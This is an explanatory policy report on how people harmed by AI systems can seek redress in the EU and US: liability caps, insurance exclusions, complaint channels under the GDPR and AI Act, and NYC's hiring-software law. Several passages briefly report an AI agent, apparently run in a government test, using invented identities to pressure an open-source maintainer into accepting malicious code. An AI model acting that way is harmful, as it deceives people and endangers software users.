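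In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to offer policies with such exclusions. AIG said it had no plans at that time to use them. Other insurers see AI as a source of new business. In 2025 the Canadian company Armilla began offering policies, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, for losses caused by AI tools that perform badly.

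An exclusion does not cancel the tenant's claim, but it can leave nobody able to pay it. Her evidence that an AI model mixed up the two women may win the case against the landlord and also give the insurer a reason not to pay. If a clerk had made the same mistake, the exclusion would not apply. In some countries, including France and Spain, an injured person can claim directly from the responsible company's insurer, but usually only for losses that the policy covers.

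### Are the caps reasonable?

Liability caps are common in software contracts. In March 2025 the contract-rating company TermScout and CodeX, Stanford University's centre for legal technology, reported that 88% of AI vendors capped their own liability, while only 33% offered an indemnity for intellectual property claims. ConductAtlas' *Liability Limitation for AI Services* reports clauses that limit liability on about 81% of platforms (284 of 352), but its sample also includes companies outside AI. Neither figure shows how high the caps are or how often large customers negotiate them away.

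The main argument for caps is cost. Suppose the screening vendor sends the developer a million files a year and pays one cent for each. Its annual fees, and therefore the cap, come to €10,000. Without the cap, a single €200,000 judgment would cost the developer twenty times what it earned from this customer that year. The developer also can't see the landlord's cut-off score or make anyone open the file. If its liability weren't capped, it might raise its prices, inspect its customers' work much more closely or refuse to serve screening companies.

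How much prices would rise depends on how often serious mistakes happen. If one file in a million led to such a judgment, full liability would add 20 cents to the cost of each file, which a screening company could easily afford. If one in 10,000 did, it would add €20. The argument about cost is therefore strongest for unreliable systems, whose makers most need a reason to improve them.

Critics object that caps leave the loss with the company least able to inspect the system. Cobbe and colleagues argue that companies selling AI services arrange their supply chains to keep control and commercial advantage while minimising their own legal risk. They add that customers, at least the smaller ones, get standard contracts. In the example, the landlord bears €170,000 of the loss. The developer can change the model for every customer at once, but it risks only €10,000 under its contract with this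 vendor.

Caps based on fees also work poorly when harm is repeated. AWS's cap, for example, applies to its total liability under the agreement, not to each victim. If a vendor's contract had a similar cap of €30,000 and a large property company lost ten cases at €200,000 each, the company could recover only €30,000 of its €2 million loss from the vendor. The vendor would have little financial reason under that contract to prevent more mistakes after the first.

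The defenders are right that the landlord has some control over the outcome, and a landlord with no liability would have little reason to use that control. But a cap can divide the cost between companies without leaving the tenant unpaid, as long as she can also sue the vendor or somebody has insurance. Drivers in the EU must have liability insurance, so that an injured pedestrian gets paid even if the driver is poor. In 2020 the European Parliament proposed a similar requirement for operators of high-risk AI systems, but it never became law.

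## Where can a complaint be sent, and who has to act on it?

Neither the European Union nor the United States has one office that takes every complaint about AI. Someone harmed by an AI system has to choose between the companies involved and several kinds of public body, and most of the bodies that must respond cannot award compensation. The EU's newest complaint channel also requires the person to know who made both the system and the model inside it.

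| Channel | Who may use it | What the complainant must already know | Is a reply owed? | Can it order a remedy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator's complaints desk | Usually anyone | Who made the decision | To GDPR requests, usually within a month | It can reverse its own decision |
| Vendor's or model developer's form | Often anyone, sometimes only account holders | The company's name, and often the exact output | To GDPR requests, if the company is a controller | It can correct its own records or block an output |
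| Platform hosting illegal content (EU) | Anyone | The content's web address | Yes | It can remove the content |
| Data protection authority (EU) | The person the data are about | Who used the data | Yes, on progress within three months | Correction, deletion or an end to the use, but no compensation |
| Equality body (EU) | People who suspect discrimination | Who refused them, and some sign of discrimination | Yes | In some countries |
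| National AI Act authority | Anyone | Which authority covers the system, and a likely breach | Depends on national procedure | It can make a company fix or withdraw a system, but not pay the victim |
| AI Office | Anyone who gives their name | Who made the system and the model, or which platform contains it | A reference number, and a notice if the complaint is outside its remit | Same as a national authority |
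| Sector regulator or ombudsman | Often only customers or residents | The organisation and its sector | Usually | Some can, but many only recommend |
| US civil rights agency | People who suspect discrimination | The landlord, employer or vendor | Yes | Sometimes, after a settlement, hearing or lawsuit |
| US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau | Consumers | The company's name | The company normally replies within 15 days | Not through the complaint itself |
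| US state attorney general | Usually anyone | The company's name | Depends on the state | Only by suing or settling |

### Complaints to companies

The operator is usually the best place to start because it can reverse its own decision without anyone proving fault. In many sectors no law requires it to answer a general complaint, but in the EU it must answer a request about personal data. A rejected rental applicant there should therefore object to the refusal and also ask the landlord for her data and the correction of any errors.

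In the EU, people who work through apps, such as drivers and couriers, can ask the company to review an automated decision such as the closure of their account. The company must reply in writing, with reasons, within two weeks. This right comes from the Platform Work Directive, which member states had to put into national law by 2 December 2026. Tenants and job applicants have no equivalent EU-wide right.

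Vendors and model developers mostly design their report forms for customers, and someone without access to a product can't use a "report" button inside it. OpenAI also has a privacy portal where people without an account can object to what ChatGPT says about them. But the form has asked for the prompts that produced the statement, and a person who heard about it from a neighbour may not have them. In the United States, a tenant-screening vendor must investigate a dispute from anyone it has reported on. In the EU, a vendor that calls itself a processor may send a tenant back to the landlord.

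Platforms have clearer duties. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a company that hosts other people's content must let anyone report illegal material, and must tell them what it decided. Someone attacked by an AI agent can file such a report without knowing who ran the agent.

### Does the vendor ever hear about the error?

An operator can settle a complaint without fixing the faulty system. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) examines this problem in Avola, a program that helps caseworkers in a Dutch city decide who is eligible for welfare benefits. An outside contractor built Avola, which applies written legal rules instead of learning from data. The city lists it in a public algorithm register, which mentions a complaints procedure.

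The researchers worked with eight people from the city, two civil society groups and the municipal ombudsman's office, and read the city's assessment of Avola's effects on fundamental rights. The city sends each complaint to the relevant department and then to the caseworker responsible for the case. It also shares incident reports with the contractor, but it was unclear whether these described residents' cases or only technical faults.

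The city did not track error rates. The staff who filled in the assessment wrote that errors occurred but were too "marginal" to quantify, though they could hardly know this without a count. The researchers concluded that the city might handle complaints one at a time and never notice a pattern. Nobody would then ask the contractor for a change, and Avola would repeat the mistake with the next resident.

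The researchers inferred this scenario from documents and interviews. They did not follow a real complaint or speak to the contractor, which may have good checks of its own, and they studied one program in one city. A firmer test would check whether a sample of complaints that a city had upheld appear in the vendor's list of faults. A private landlord seems even less likely than a city to pass errors on, since it may see only one or two a year and has already let the flat.

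### Regulators and ombudsmen

In the EU, a data protection authority is usually the strongest public channel for someone harmed by a decision. She can complain in the country where she lives or works, or where the breach took place. The authority must investigate as far as appropriate, and she can go to court if it tells her nothing for three months. It can order a company to correct or delete her data, but only a court can award her damages.

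Equality bodies suit people who suspect discrimination but cannot yet prove it. All of them advise complainants, some bring court cases, and a few issue binding decisions. Ombudsmen mainly deal with public services. In the Dutch city, the ombudsman can investigate independently and the city has to cooperate, but a tenant with a private landlord would normally have no ombudsman to complain to.

American agencies handle complaints differently. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau forwards complaints about credit and tenant-screening reports to the company and asks it to respond, although the bureau has cut back its work sharply since 2025. The Federal Trade Commission collects reports to find patterns and does not resolve individual ones. The Department of Housing and Urban Development must investigate a discrimination complaint if it arrives within a year of the person being refused housing.

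Job applicants generally have to file with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission before they can sue under federal discrimination law. In September 2025 the commission decided to close its pending complaints based on disparate impact, the legal theory most often used against hiring software. The applicants can still sue, but without the commission's help.

State attorneys general act for the public and choose their own cases. Many will also forward a complaint to the company for free and ask it to respond.

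### How the AI Act divides complaints

Article 85 of the AI Act, reproduced in *EU AI Act*, lets any person or organisation complain to the relevant market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act against companies. The complainant needs grounds to believe that someone has broken the Act, but does not have to be the person harmed. The authority must take the complaint "into account" in its supervision, but the article does not require it to investigate or issue a decision.

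According to the Act's preamble, in the copy published by Springlex, EU and national law "already provide effective remedies" to people whose rights AI has affected. That is optimistic, given the gaps in liability law. The duties for Annex III high-risk systems do not apply until December 2027, so until then a complaint under Article 85 can rest only on rules already in force, such as the ban on certain practices or the duty to tell people they are dealing with a chatbot.

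Some complaints go to the European Commission's AI Office instead of a national authority. PPC Land, a marketing trade publication, reports that the Office's complaint tool was documented by 31 July 2026. The tool takes only complaints about AI systems that the Office alone has authority over. These are systems developed by the same company or corporate group as the general-purpose model they run on, and systems that are part of a very large online platform or search engine designated under the Digital Services Act.

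| System | Who made the system and the model | Where an AI Act complaint goes |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | OpenAI made both | AI Office |
| Tenant-screening software on a bought-in model | Two unrelated companies | National authority |
| The same software after the model developer buys the vendor | One corporate group | Probably the AI Office |
| An AI feature that is part of LinkedIn | Makes no difference | AI Office |
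| A safety system for a power grid | Makes no difference | National authority |

Two tenants harmed by the same error could therefore have to complain to different authorities, because one vendor trained its own model and the other rented one. A vendor can also switch models between the refusal and the complaint. The tenant with a two-line email doesn't know who trained the model or whether the vendor has switched.

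The same rule applies to AI agents. In *There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU*, the law firm CMS expects the AI Office to supervise agents that come from the developer of the underlying model. A national authority would supervise an agent that someone built from free software and another company's model.

Even careful complainants could send a complaint to the wrong authority. PPC Land points out that the amended Act leaves more systems with national authorities than the tool's page lists, including systems provided by financial institutions. It also interprets the AI Office's exclusive competence as covering only providers, so an advertiser using a platform's AI would stay under its national regulator. The European Commission's page, however, invites complaints about deployers as well.

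Complainants do not need a link to the company, as Latvia's central bank explains in *Whistleblower tool and Complaints tool for AI Act*. They must give their name, the country where the incident happened and a detailed description of the suspected breach. Only people with a professional connection to a provider can report anonymously, through a separate whistleblower tool.

Outsiders also cannot use the tool to complain that a model developer has broken its own duties, such as those on documentation and systemic risk. A third channel takes those complaints, but only from companies that have built a product on the model. If the tenant's problem began in the model, she would depend on the vendor to complain about its own supplier. The vendor would have to give its name, and the model developer could then see the file.

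People who use the general tool may be similarly exposed. The Commission has drafted rules for AI Office proceedings about AI systems. In *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (2026), the Future of Life Institute asked for better protection of third parties who supply information.

### What happens to a misdirected complaint

The AI Office tells people if their complaint is outside its remit. According to the European Commission, it may also refer the complaint to the right national authority or to a body that protects fundamental rights, if appropriate and if the person has agreed beforehand, but it has not promised to do so. A complainant who is unsure whether the AI Office is the right body can consent to a referral in the first message and keep the reference number.

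The AI Act does not require a national authority to forward a complaint that another authority should handle, but national law may. Dutch authorities must forward a document to the authority that is clearly responsible for it and tell the sender. Austrian authorities must either forward a misdirected document or refer the sender to the right office, but the sender bears the risk of delay.

The GDPR has a more developed system, in which the authority where a company has its main EU base leads cross-border cases. In April 2024 the privacy group noyb complained in Austria that ChatGPT had given a wrong date of birth for a public figure. Because OpenAI's European base is in Ireland, the case moved to the Irish authority, which received it in September and was still working on it in March 2025. The complainant did not have to start again, but the transfer took about five months. The AI Act requires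 logs to be kept for at least six months, so a transfer that long would use up most of the minimum period.

### Are the national authorities ready?

EU countries had until 2 August 2025 to name their AI Act authorities and a single point of contact. By March 2026, the European Commission's list had contact points for only eight of the 27 countries, according to *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), a note from the European Parliament's research service. Three of the eight still awaited final adoption (European Commission, *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*).

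The number has risen slightly since. A country-by-country overview by the Future of Life Institute, dated 17 June 2026, lists ten countries as having designated a contact point. All of these except Spain had also appointed the other authorities the Act requires. Six countries had appointed no authority.

Later counts include different sets of authorities. *Who Will Enforce the EU AI Act?* (Cabas Arráiz, 2026) lists 41 market surveillance authorities across the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway by September, including some that do not yet appear in the Commission's databases. CMS counts about 2,000 because it includes every product regulator, such as a Greek recycling agency. The tenant can ignore nearly all of these, but she still has to find the right one, which in Ireland would mean choosing among 15.

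Even a formal appointment may not give people somewhere to complain. The Future of Life Institute lists Denmark among the nine countries that are ready, because of a 2025 law. But in August 2026 the responsible Danish ministry said it was still working on naming supervisors, according to B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026). A bill had lapsed when Denmark called an election. The most likely explanation for the discrepancy is that the 2025 law did not cover the transparency rules that had just taken effect. Johan Busse, who chairs Denmark's Data Ethics Council, said that someone who finds an unlabelled deepfake has no real way to complain.

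It is also uncertain how much contact points will help the public. Euronews (2025) described them as the main liaison with the public and with other governments, but Germany's Federal Network Agency, in *Single Point of Contact*, describes its own as serving the AI Office and other authorities.

All 27 EU countries have at least named the bodies that protect fundamental rights under the AI Act, such as data protection authorities and equality bodies. CMS counts 208 such bodies. They can demand documents about high-risk systems, and most were taking complaints long before the Act.

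### Incident reports are a separate system

A complaint is a request for someone to act on a person's case, while an incident report, usually filed by the company, notifies an authority that something serious has gone wrong. Under Article 73 of the AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must report a serious incident to the national authority within 15 days of becoming aware of it, or 10 days if someone has died. Serious incidents include serious harm to health or property and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. The duty will probably have little effect on Annex III systems before December 2027.

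The company does not have to tell the person harmed that it has filed a report, and she has no right to read it. But her complaint could lead to a report, because an operator that discovers a serious incident must tell the provider immediately. A complaint that the operator recognises as serious should therefore reach the provider. If a caseworker treats the complaint as a single mistake, the provider may never learn of anything to report.

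Authorities can also learn about incidents late. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's negotiators on the AI Act, complained that the EU had heard about the Hugging Face break-in from a company's blog post. By November the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been and where the EU was affected, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). The answers may improve supervision, but the Commission did not ask on behalf of any particular victim.

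Public incident databases have no power over companies, but they can help an outsider find people with the same problem or the name of a company. Two independent projects, the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC, collect cases from news reports and public submissions. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor based on news articles. The AI Incident Database's *Claude Mythos 5* page, for example, covers AISI's cybersecurity test and lists Anthropic and OpenAI as developers, AISI as deployer, and open-source maintainers among those harmed.

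Such entries need checking before anyone relies on them. The OECD's *Student Uncovers Rogue AI Attempting GitHub Supply-Chain Attack*, an AI-generated summary that appears to describe the same events, says that a British government lab developed the AI. The lab ran the agent, but other companies had developed the models. Someone using this entry to decide whether to complain to the AI Office or a national authority would be wrong about who developed the AI.

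### Where three people could complain

If she lives in the EU, the refused tenant should start by asking the landlord, and then the vendor, for her data and a correction. If either company refuses or does not answer, she can complain to the data protection authority in her own country without knowing who trained the model. She could also try an equality body if she suspects that the name matching works worse for people of her ethnic origin. A complaint under the AI Act would probably go to a national authority, but would add little before December 2027.

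In the United States, she should dispute the report with the screening company and tell the landlord about the dispute. If she does not know the company's name, she can ask the landlord for it and report a refusal to the state attorney general.

Suppose ChatGPT falsely tells people that a man was convicted of fraud. He should save the prompt and the answer, and he can ask OpenAI to correct or delete the statement even though he is not a customer. If that fails and he lives in the EU, he can complain to his data protection authority, because the GDPR requires personal data to be accurate.

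A complaint under the AI Act would go to the AI Office, because OpenAI made both the system and the model. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, notes that the Commission has also designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine. But the AI Act has no general rule that a chatbot's statements must be true, so he could still have no breach to report. If he had found the statement in a small company's app, he would need to know whose model the app used before he could choose the authority.

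The third person maintains a free software project on GitHub, and an AI agent using invented identities presses her to accept malicious code. She should report the accounts to GitHub and ask it to keep a copy of them. GitHub can remove the accounts without knowing who is behind them. If the code has reached anyone's computer, the police or the national cybersecurity agency may act too.

She could hardly choose an AI Act authority, because the accounts look like people to her. If she later learned that AISI had run the agent on other companies' models, that would suggest that the AI Office was not the right authority, and it is doubtful that the Act would cover a British government test at all. Uuk cites a *New York Times* report that it was unclear whether the Act covered the Hugging Face breach, because the Act generally exempts tests before a model's release. The Act's duties for deployers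 also do not cover personal, non-professional use, such as a home user running an agent.

### One entry point, a duty to forward, or an ombudsman?

Euronews' *EU needs European digital agency to close enforcement gap, experts say* (2026) reports a proposal for a single agency to make the EU's digital rules work in practice. CMS agrees that one AI regulator would be easier but considers it impossible, because nobody can now supervise banks without supervising the AI they use. This objection is persuasive for investigations, but it does not rule out a single entry point that takes complaints and leaves the decisions to the existing authorities.

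The cheapest reform would be to require each authority to forward a misdirected complaint to the right one within, say, ten working days, and to tell the complainant where it went. The Dutch rule shows that this can work, but it applies only when another authority is clearly responsible, and with AI nobody may know which authority that is. Two authorities could then pass the same complaint back and forth unless one of them had to keep it until they agreed who should handle it. People would also need a chance to object to the forwarding, since a complaint about a job or an illness may contain details they do not want to share widely.

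Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, proposed an ombudsman in 2022, according to Route Fifty's *Make AI accountable by adding redress tools, researchers say*. The office would investigate and resolve disputes, and keep a public record of incidents that companies could learn from. It might notice that one vendor's software had caused complaints against forty landlords, a pattern no single landlord could see. Such an office would fill the gap that de Troya and colleagues suspected in the Dutch city.

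The office would also need technical staff, which existing ombudsmen may not have. One ombudsman staff member in the Dutch study said their work was more about "the human interest" than about systems. If the office could only make recommendations, a person might wait a year for a favourable opinion and then have to start again in court.

She could lose the case because of the delay. An American job applicant usually has 180 or 300 days to file a federal discrimination charge, and a complaint to the wrong office does not normally stop the clock. From the start, the date any new office receives a complaint should therefore count as the filing date with every authority, and the office should immediately tell the companies to keep their records.

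The cost depends mostly on how much the office does. Suppose it receives 10,000 complaints a year. Staff can direct 8,000 of them in half an hour each, but the other 2,000 take a full day each because someone has to find out which companies were involved. That is 20,000 hours of work, or about 12 or 13 full-time staff, and the harder complaints account for four-fifths of it. By comparison, the AI Office's AI safety unit has only about 40 people, according to the *New York Times* report that Uuk cites.

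A government could save most of that money by leaving out the tracing, but the office would then add little, because the tenant would still have to find the vendor herself. The office would be more useful if it could require an operator, such as the landlord, to name its suppliers within a few days, since the landlord can do this far more easily than the tenant can.

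## How often do complaints lead to a remedy?

Nobody knows how often people harmed by AI systems get a remedy. Some regulators publish the share of complaints that succeeded. These figures leave out everyone who never complained, and for most decisions made with AI, nobody has counted those people.

### The missing denominator

Suppose that errors in AI systems lead landlords, employers and lenders to wrongly refuse 1,000 people. All the rates in this example are invented:

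| Stage | Share who get this far from the stage before | People left |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongly refused | | 1,000 |
| Learn that AI was involved | 40% | 400 |
| Complain | 25% | 100 |
| Reach a body that can act | 50% | 50 |
| Obtain a remedy | 30% | 15 |

The bodies that heard the 50 complaints could truthfully report a success rate of 30%. Among everyone harmed, the rate is 1.5%.

Success rates are also a poor way to compare countries. In a second country, only 20% of the people wrongly refused might learn about the AI, but 60% of the complaints heard might succeed. If the other rates were the same, 15 people would again get a remedy, even though the second country's regulators would look twice as effective.

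Even if regulators granted a remedy in all 50 cases, 950 people would still have none. If everyone who knew about the AI complained and the rates at later stages stayed the same, remedies would rise from 15 to 60. In practice those rates would probably fall, because the people who complain now are likely to have stronger cases than those who don't.

### What followed 1,060 recorded incidents

Xiao, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *What Comes After Harm?*, made one of the largest attempts to count responses to AI harm. They took 1,060 incidents that the AIAAIC database had recorded before December 2024 and looked for ten types of response, including these:

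| Response | Share of incidents |
|---|---|
| Public statement by the organisation responsible | 51% |
| Investigation | 34% |
| Start of legal action | 17% |
| Removal of content or recall of a product | 11% |
| Fine, criminal charge, dismissal or similar penalty | 11% |
| Compensation | 6% |
| Permanent shutdown of a product or feature | 4% |

Xiao and colleagues report "attribution" in 47% of incidents and some "remedy" in 25%, but they define both terms broadly. Attribution means that somebody started an investigation or legal action, even if nobody established who was responsible. Remedy includes fines, which usually go to the state, and the dismissal of employees.

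Compensation is a better measure of what harmed people received, and it occurred in only 65 incidents. In one, which resembled the refused tenant's case, two related background-check companies provided $10.5 million in relief over inaccurate reports. But the 6% is a share of incidents, so it does not give one person's chance of being paid, since thousands of people may be compensated, or receive nothing, after a single incident.

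Affected users started legal action in 84 incidents, and affected non-users did so in 27. This could mean that non-users find it harder to sue, or that fewer of the recorded incidents harmed them.

The researchers first read the incident summaries themselves and developed their categories from 200 incidents in which somebody had done more than make a statement. They then had GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI language model, classify the full set. In a comparison on 200 incidents, the model's answers matched human labels 87% of the time on the type of response and 79% of the time on who responded. The human coders agreed with each other 93% and 90% of the time, respectively.

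That accuracy is good enough to show that statements are far more common than payments, but it makes counts of rare responses less reliable. If the model had wrongly recorded compensation in 3% of the incidents that had none, about 30 of the 65 cases would be mistakes. It may also have missed some payments, and the overall accuracy figure does not show which error was more common.

A larger problem with the sample is that AIAAIC draws mainly on news reports. Journalists are more likely to cover a harm once somebody has sued or a regulator has imposed a fine, so the database probably overrepresents cases that got a response. It also misses some responses, because confidential settlements and quiet corrections rarely make the news. For people like the tenant, the first bias is probably much stronger, since journalists hardly ever report a single refused application.

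### New York City's hiring-software law

New York City has tried to make employers disclose their use of hiring software, which should make it easier for applicants to complain. Under the City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021), employers and employment agencies must meet three conditions before they use an "automated employment decision tool":

- An independent auditor must have checked the tool for bias by sex, race and ethnicity within the past year.
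- The employer must publish a summary of the results on its website.
- Candidates in the city must get a notice that the employer will use the tool, which qualifications and characteristics it assesses, and what type of data it collects.

The main figure in a bias audit is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate. If the software passes 50% of men and 35% of women, the ratio for women is 0.7. American employment regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.7 and keep using the software, unless doing so breaks another law.

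DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) explains that New York City's law applies only when an employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers could therefore use identical software, and only one might have to publish anything. Each employer decides for itself whether the law applies.

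A candidate can ask for a different selection process, but the employer does not have to offer one unless another law requires it.

### What students found on employers' websites

In the autumn of 2023, a few months after enforcement began, 155 Cornell University students searched the websites of 391 employers for the required documents. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices from 13 (Wright and colleagues, *Null Compliance*, 2024). Among the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had posted a report and 12 a notice.

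The students had training and spent up to 30 minutes on each employer. They typically clicked through 17 to 19 pages before giving up on finding a document. An ordinary applicant would probably have given up sooner. Employers that complied put their documents in footers, on careers pages and in lists of other legal notices.

Wright and colleagues warn that the missing reports do not show that about 95% of employers broke the law. An employer without a report might not use such software, might use it in a way the law does not cover, or might have put the report where the students could not find it. Some employers may have sent notices only to job applicants, and the students did not apply. The researchers use the term "null compliance" for cases where outsiders cannot tell whether a missing document is a violation.

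They also wrote to the employers, and 23 of the 26 that replied said the law did not apply to them. One said it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York City. Stopping may have protected applicants in the city from biased software, but it also means that a disclosure law can lead to fewer disclosures.

The published audits looked surprisingly good, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. In a companion study, however, people who work in auditing said that many tools on the market fall below that level, and some had clients who paid for an audit and then decided not to publish it. An employer that keeps a bad result private risks a fine of up to $1,500 a day under Local Law 144, but publishing it may give applicants evidence for a much larger discrimination claim.

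The sample came largely from employers that had hired Cornell graduates, so it provides little evidence about warehouses or restaurants. Researchers found more documents in later searches, and Metaxa and colleagues (2025) collected 116 public bias audits from the period up to early November 2024. We still can't calculate a compliance rate, because nobody knows how many employers should have published an audit.

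### What happened to the complaints

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law and, on its page *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, invites people to report employers that skip the audit or the notices. Early on, a spokesperson told Columbia News Service that the city had received no complaints about the law (*City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back*).

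In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies in the state, published a review of the law's first two years of enforcement. *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) says the department had received "very few" complaints. A vendor's blog post, *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026* (2026), puts the number at two.

The auditors tested the complaint system by calling 311, the city's general telephone line, and describing problems with hiring software. DLA Piper reports that 75% of the calls never reached DCWP. According to the vendor's post, there were 12 calls, which would mean that nine did not get through to the agency. With so few calls, the true share that fail to reach DCWP could plausibly be anywhere from about 43% to 95%, but even 43% would be bad for a system that depends on complaints.

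Timko and Schmidt add in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that 311 told one test caller to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law. 311 also failed to record most of the test calls as complaints about hiring software. Some real complaints may also have gone unrecorded, so the official total may be too low. The online instructions did not explain how to file this kind of complaint.

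DCWP had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, which concerned matters such as the quality of the audits, the independence of the companies' auditors and the way employers had posted the results. DCWP has not confirmed these violations.

All 32 companies came from lists of employers that had already published an audit, so a review like this can find bad audits but not employers that secretly use software and publish nothing. Applicants to those employers are the least likely to complain, because they have no reason to suspect that software was used.

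Even a properly handled complaint would have done little for the applicant. The penalty is a fine of $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. The law does not require the employer to reconsider anyone, and Wright and colleagues note that it gives job seekers no right to sue. An applicant who reports a missing notice may help future applicants, but would need a discrimination claim or some other claim to get a remedy for the lost job.

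### The city's response and the changes in 2026

DCWP told the auditors that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and that it relied mainly on complaints because its resources were limited. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to provide clearer instructions, train staff, track complaints better and get more help from the city's technology office, which it had rarely consulted.

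According to Timko and Schmidt, the department declined to study why it received so few complaints, to set up a process for finding violations without them, or to fully investigate the potential violations the auditors had found. The first refusal is especially unfortunate because, without that study, the department cannot tell whether two complaints in two years mean that employers obey the law or that applicants don't know about it.

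DCWP testified to the City Council in June 2025 that it was not an expert in artificial intelligence or discrimination, and that the previous city government had given it no new resources for the job. Wright and colleagues wrote that the law does not allow the department to investigate on its own initiative, but the Comptroller's auditors concluded that it does.

Sam Levine, a former federal consumer protection official, took over the department in early 2026. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department now has more money and staff and a new research division, and that automated decisions are one of its priorities. Levine spoke at a City Council hearing on AI in October. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reports that, in a speech the week before, he had outlined a strategy that emphasises enforcing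 existing laws.

The city has also passed *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026), which requires a study of how algorithmic and employment decision tools affect employees. The study could examine some of what DCWP declined to examine, particularly if researchers ask workers whether they received a notice and what they did next. More inspectors should find more violations, which would improve compliance with the notice rules, but a rise in fines would not show that more applicants had obtained a remedy.

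### Who starts successful challenges?

Pi, Lichner and colleagues (2026), in *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI*, studied 43 cases reported in the news in which people made specific demands of a company or public body over an AI system. Affected individuals usually started the challenge when the harm was concrete and it was clear whom it had hurt. Public-interest groups supported them or acted for larger populations. Unions, professional bodies and employees often objected before any harm had occurred, and regulators started some cases.

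Pi and colleagues do not give a success rate for each group, and their sample could not support one. They chose well-documented cases to cover a wide variety of disputes and searched for words such as "lawsuit" and "protest", so an applicant who wrote one letter and gave up would not appear. The cases still give some idea of what successful challenges have in common.

Four disputes ended within a year:

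- British students forced the government to drop the algorithm that set their 2020 A-level grades.
- Stanford University withdrew an algorithm for distributing COVID-19 vaccines.
- The National Eating Disorders Association in the United States shut down its chatbot after a user reported harmful advice.
- The makers of a South Korean chatbot called Lee Luda shut it down.

In all four cases, the harm was immediate, the responsible organisation was obvious, and it had an alternative it could easily adopt. British students, for example, did not have to work out who had set their grades, whereas the refused tenant and Scott Shambaugh had to spend much of their effort trying to work out who was responsible.

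Other people won their cases but waited years for a full remedy. Some American states use formulas to set how much care a person receives through Medicaid, the public health programme for people on low incomes. When recipients in Idaho challenged cuts made with such a formula, the state called the formula a trade secret. The recipients then argued instead that the state had denied them a fair chance to contest the cuts. A court-mandated replacement for the formula followed in 2017, but the state had not fully implemented it by 2026, fourteen years after the dispute began.

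Payments to individuals and changes to the system often don't happen together. Officials in Arkansas restored benefits to people whose home-care hours an algorithm had cut, but resisted an audit of the algorithm and, at first, its withdrawal. Character.AI changed its product first, restricting chats for minors before any of the families' lawsuits against it had ended. A database that recorded both cases just as "successful" would not show whether a family received something or only saw the product change.

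Support from an organisation helps, but Pi and colleagues found that it could not replace a body with the power to enforce a decision. Authors sued Anthropic under American copyright law over pirated books and reached a settlement. Several European data protection authorities fined Clearview AI, an American facial-recognition company, but it has largely avoided paying because it has no establishment or assets in the EU.

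A legal aid office or tenants' group that sees many refusals may be more useful to the tenant than complaining more forcefully. Pi and colleagues also advise people to map the supply chain early and to argue about fair procedure as well as the technology. The Idaho case supports this advice, but one case is weak evidence that it would work against a private landlord, who does not owe applicants the same procedural rights as a state does.

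### Would people sue if they knew?

RAND, an American research organisation, ran a survey experiment on people's willingness to sue over decisions made by AI. Because RAND told respondents that an AI was involved, the experiment can help show what people would do once they know, but not how many find out.

The survey also measured intentions. A real tenant would have to find a lawyer, pay fees and perhaps ask the next landlord for a reference while the case is going on, so the share who would sue in real life is probably lower. In the invented example, the share who would sue cannot exceed the 40% who learned about the AI.

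### Complaint systems that publish their results

Some older complaint systems publish results, and a few also publish how many people could have complained. The health insurance figures below come from KFF, an American health policy research organisation, and the platform figures come from the European Commission. The privacy group noyb calculated the figure for data protection authorities.

| System | Share of refusals challenged | Outcome of the challenges | Share of all refusals reversed |
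|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage, requests for approval of treatment, 2023 | 11.7% | 81.7% fully or partly reversed | About 9.6% |
| Insurance bought through HealthCare.gov, 2023 | Under 1% | 44% reversed | Under 0.5% |
| EU dispute bodies for online platforms, first half of 2025 | Unknown | 52% of closed cases reversed | Unknown |
| EU data protection authorities, 2018–2023 | Unknown | 1.3% of cases led to a fine | Unknown |

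Medicare Advantage, the private health plans for older and disabled Americans, is the closest real case to the 1,000-person example. Out of every 1,000 people whose plan refused to approve a treatment, about 117 appealed and about 96 got the refusal changed. This 82% success rate does not mean that 82% of all refusals were wrong, because patients with a strong case are more likely to appeal, and some win because their doctor sends in a missing document.

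These figures probably overstate how often people harmed by AI get a remedy. A patient receives a written refusal with instructions for appealing, already knows which insurer to contact, and often has a doctor who can argue the case. The tenant received only a two-line email. Even with these advantages, nearly nine in ten patients did not appeal, so most people would probably still go without a remedy if better notices were the only change.

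Insurers use software in some of these decisions, but the figures do not separate those cases, and doing so fairly would be hard. Pi and colleagues describe a lawsuit in which UnitedHealth, a large American insurer, argues that its algorithm only advises the people who make the decisions. An insurer that takes this view might not count a refusal as an AI decision.

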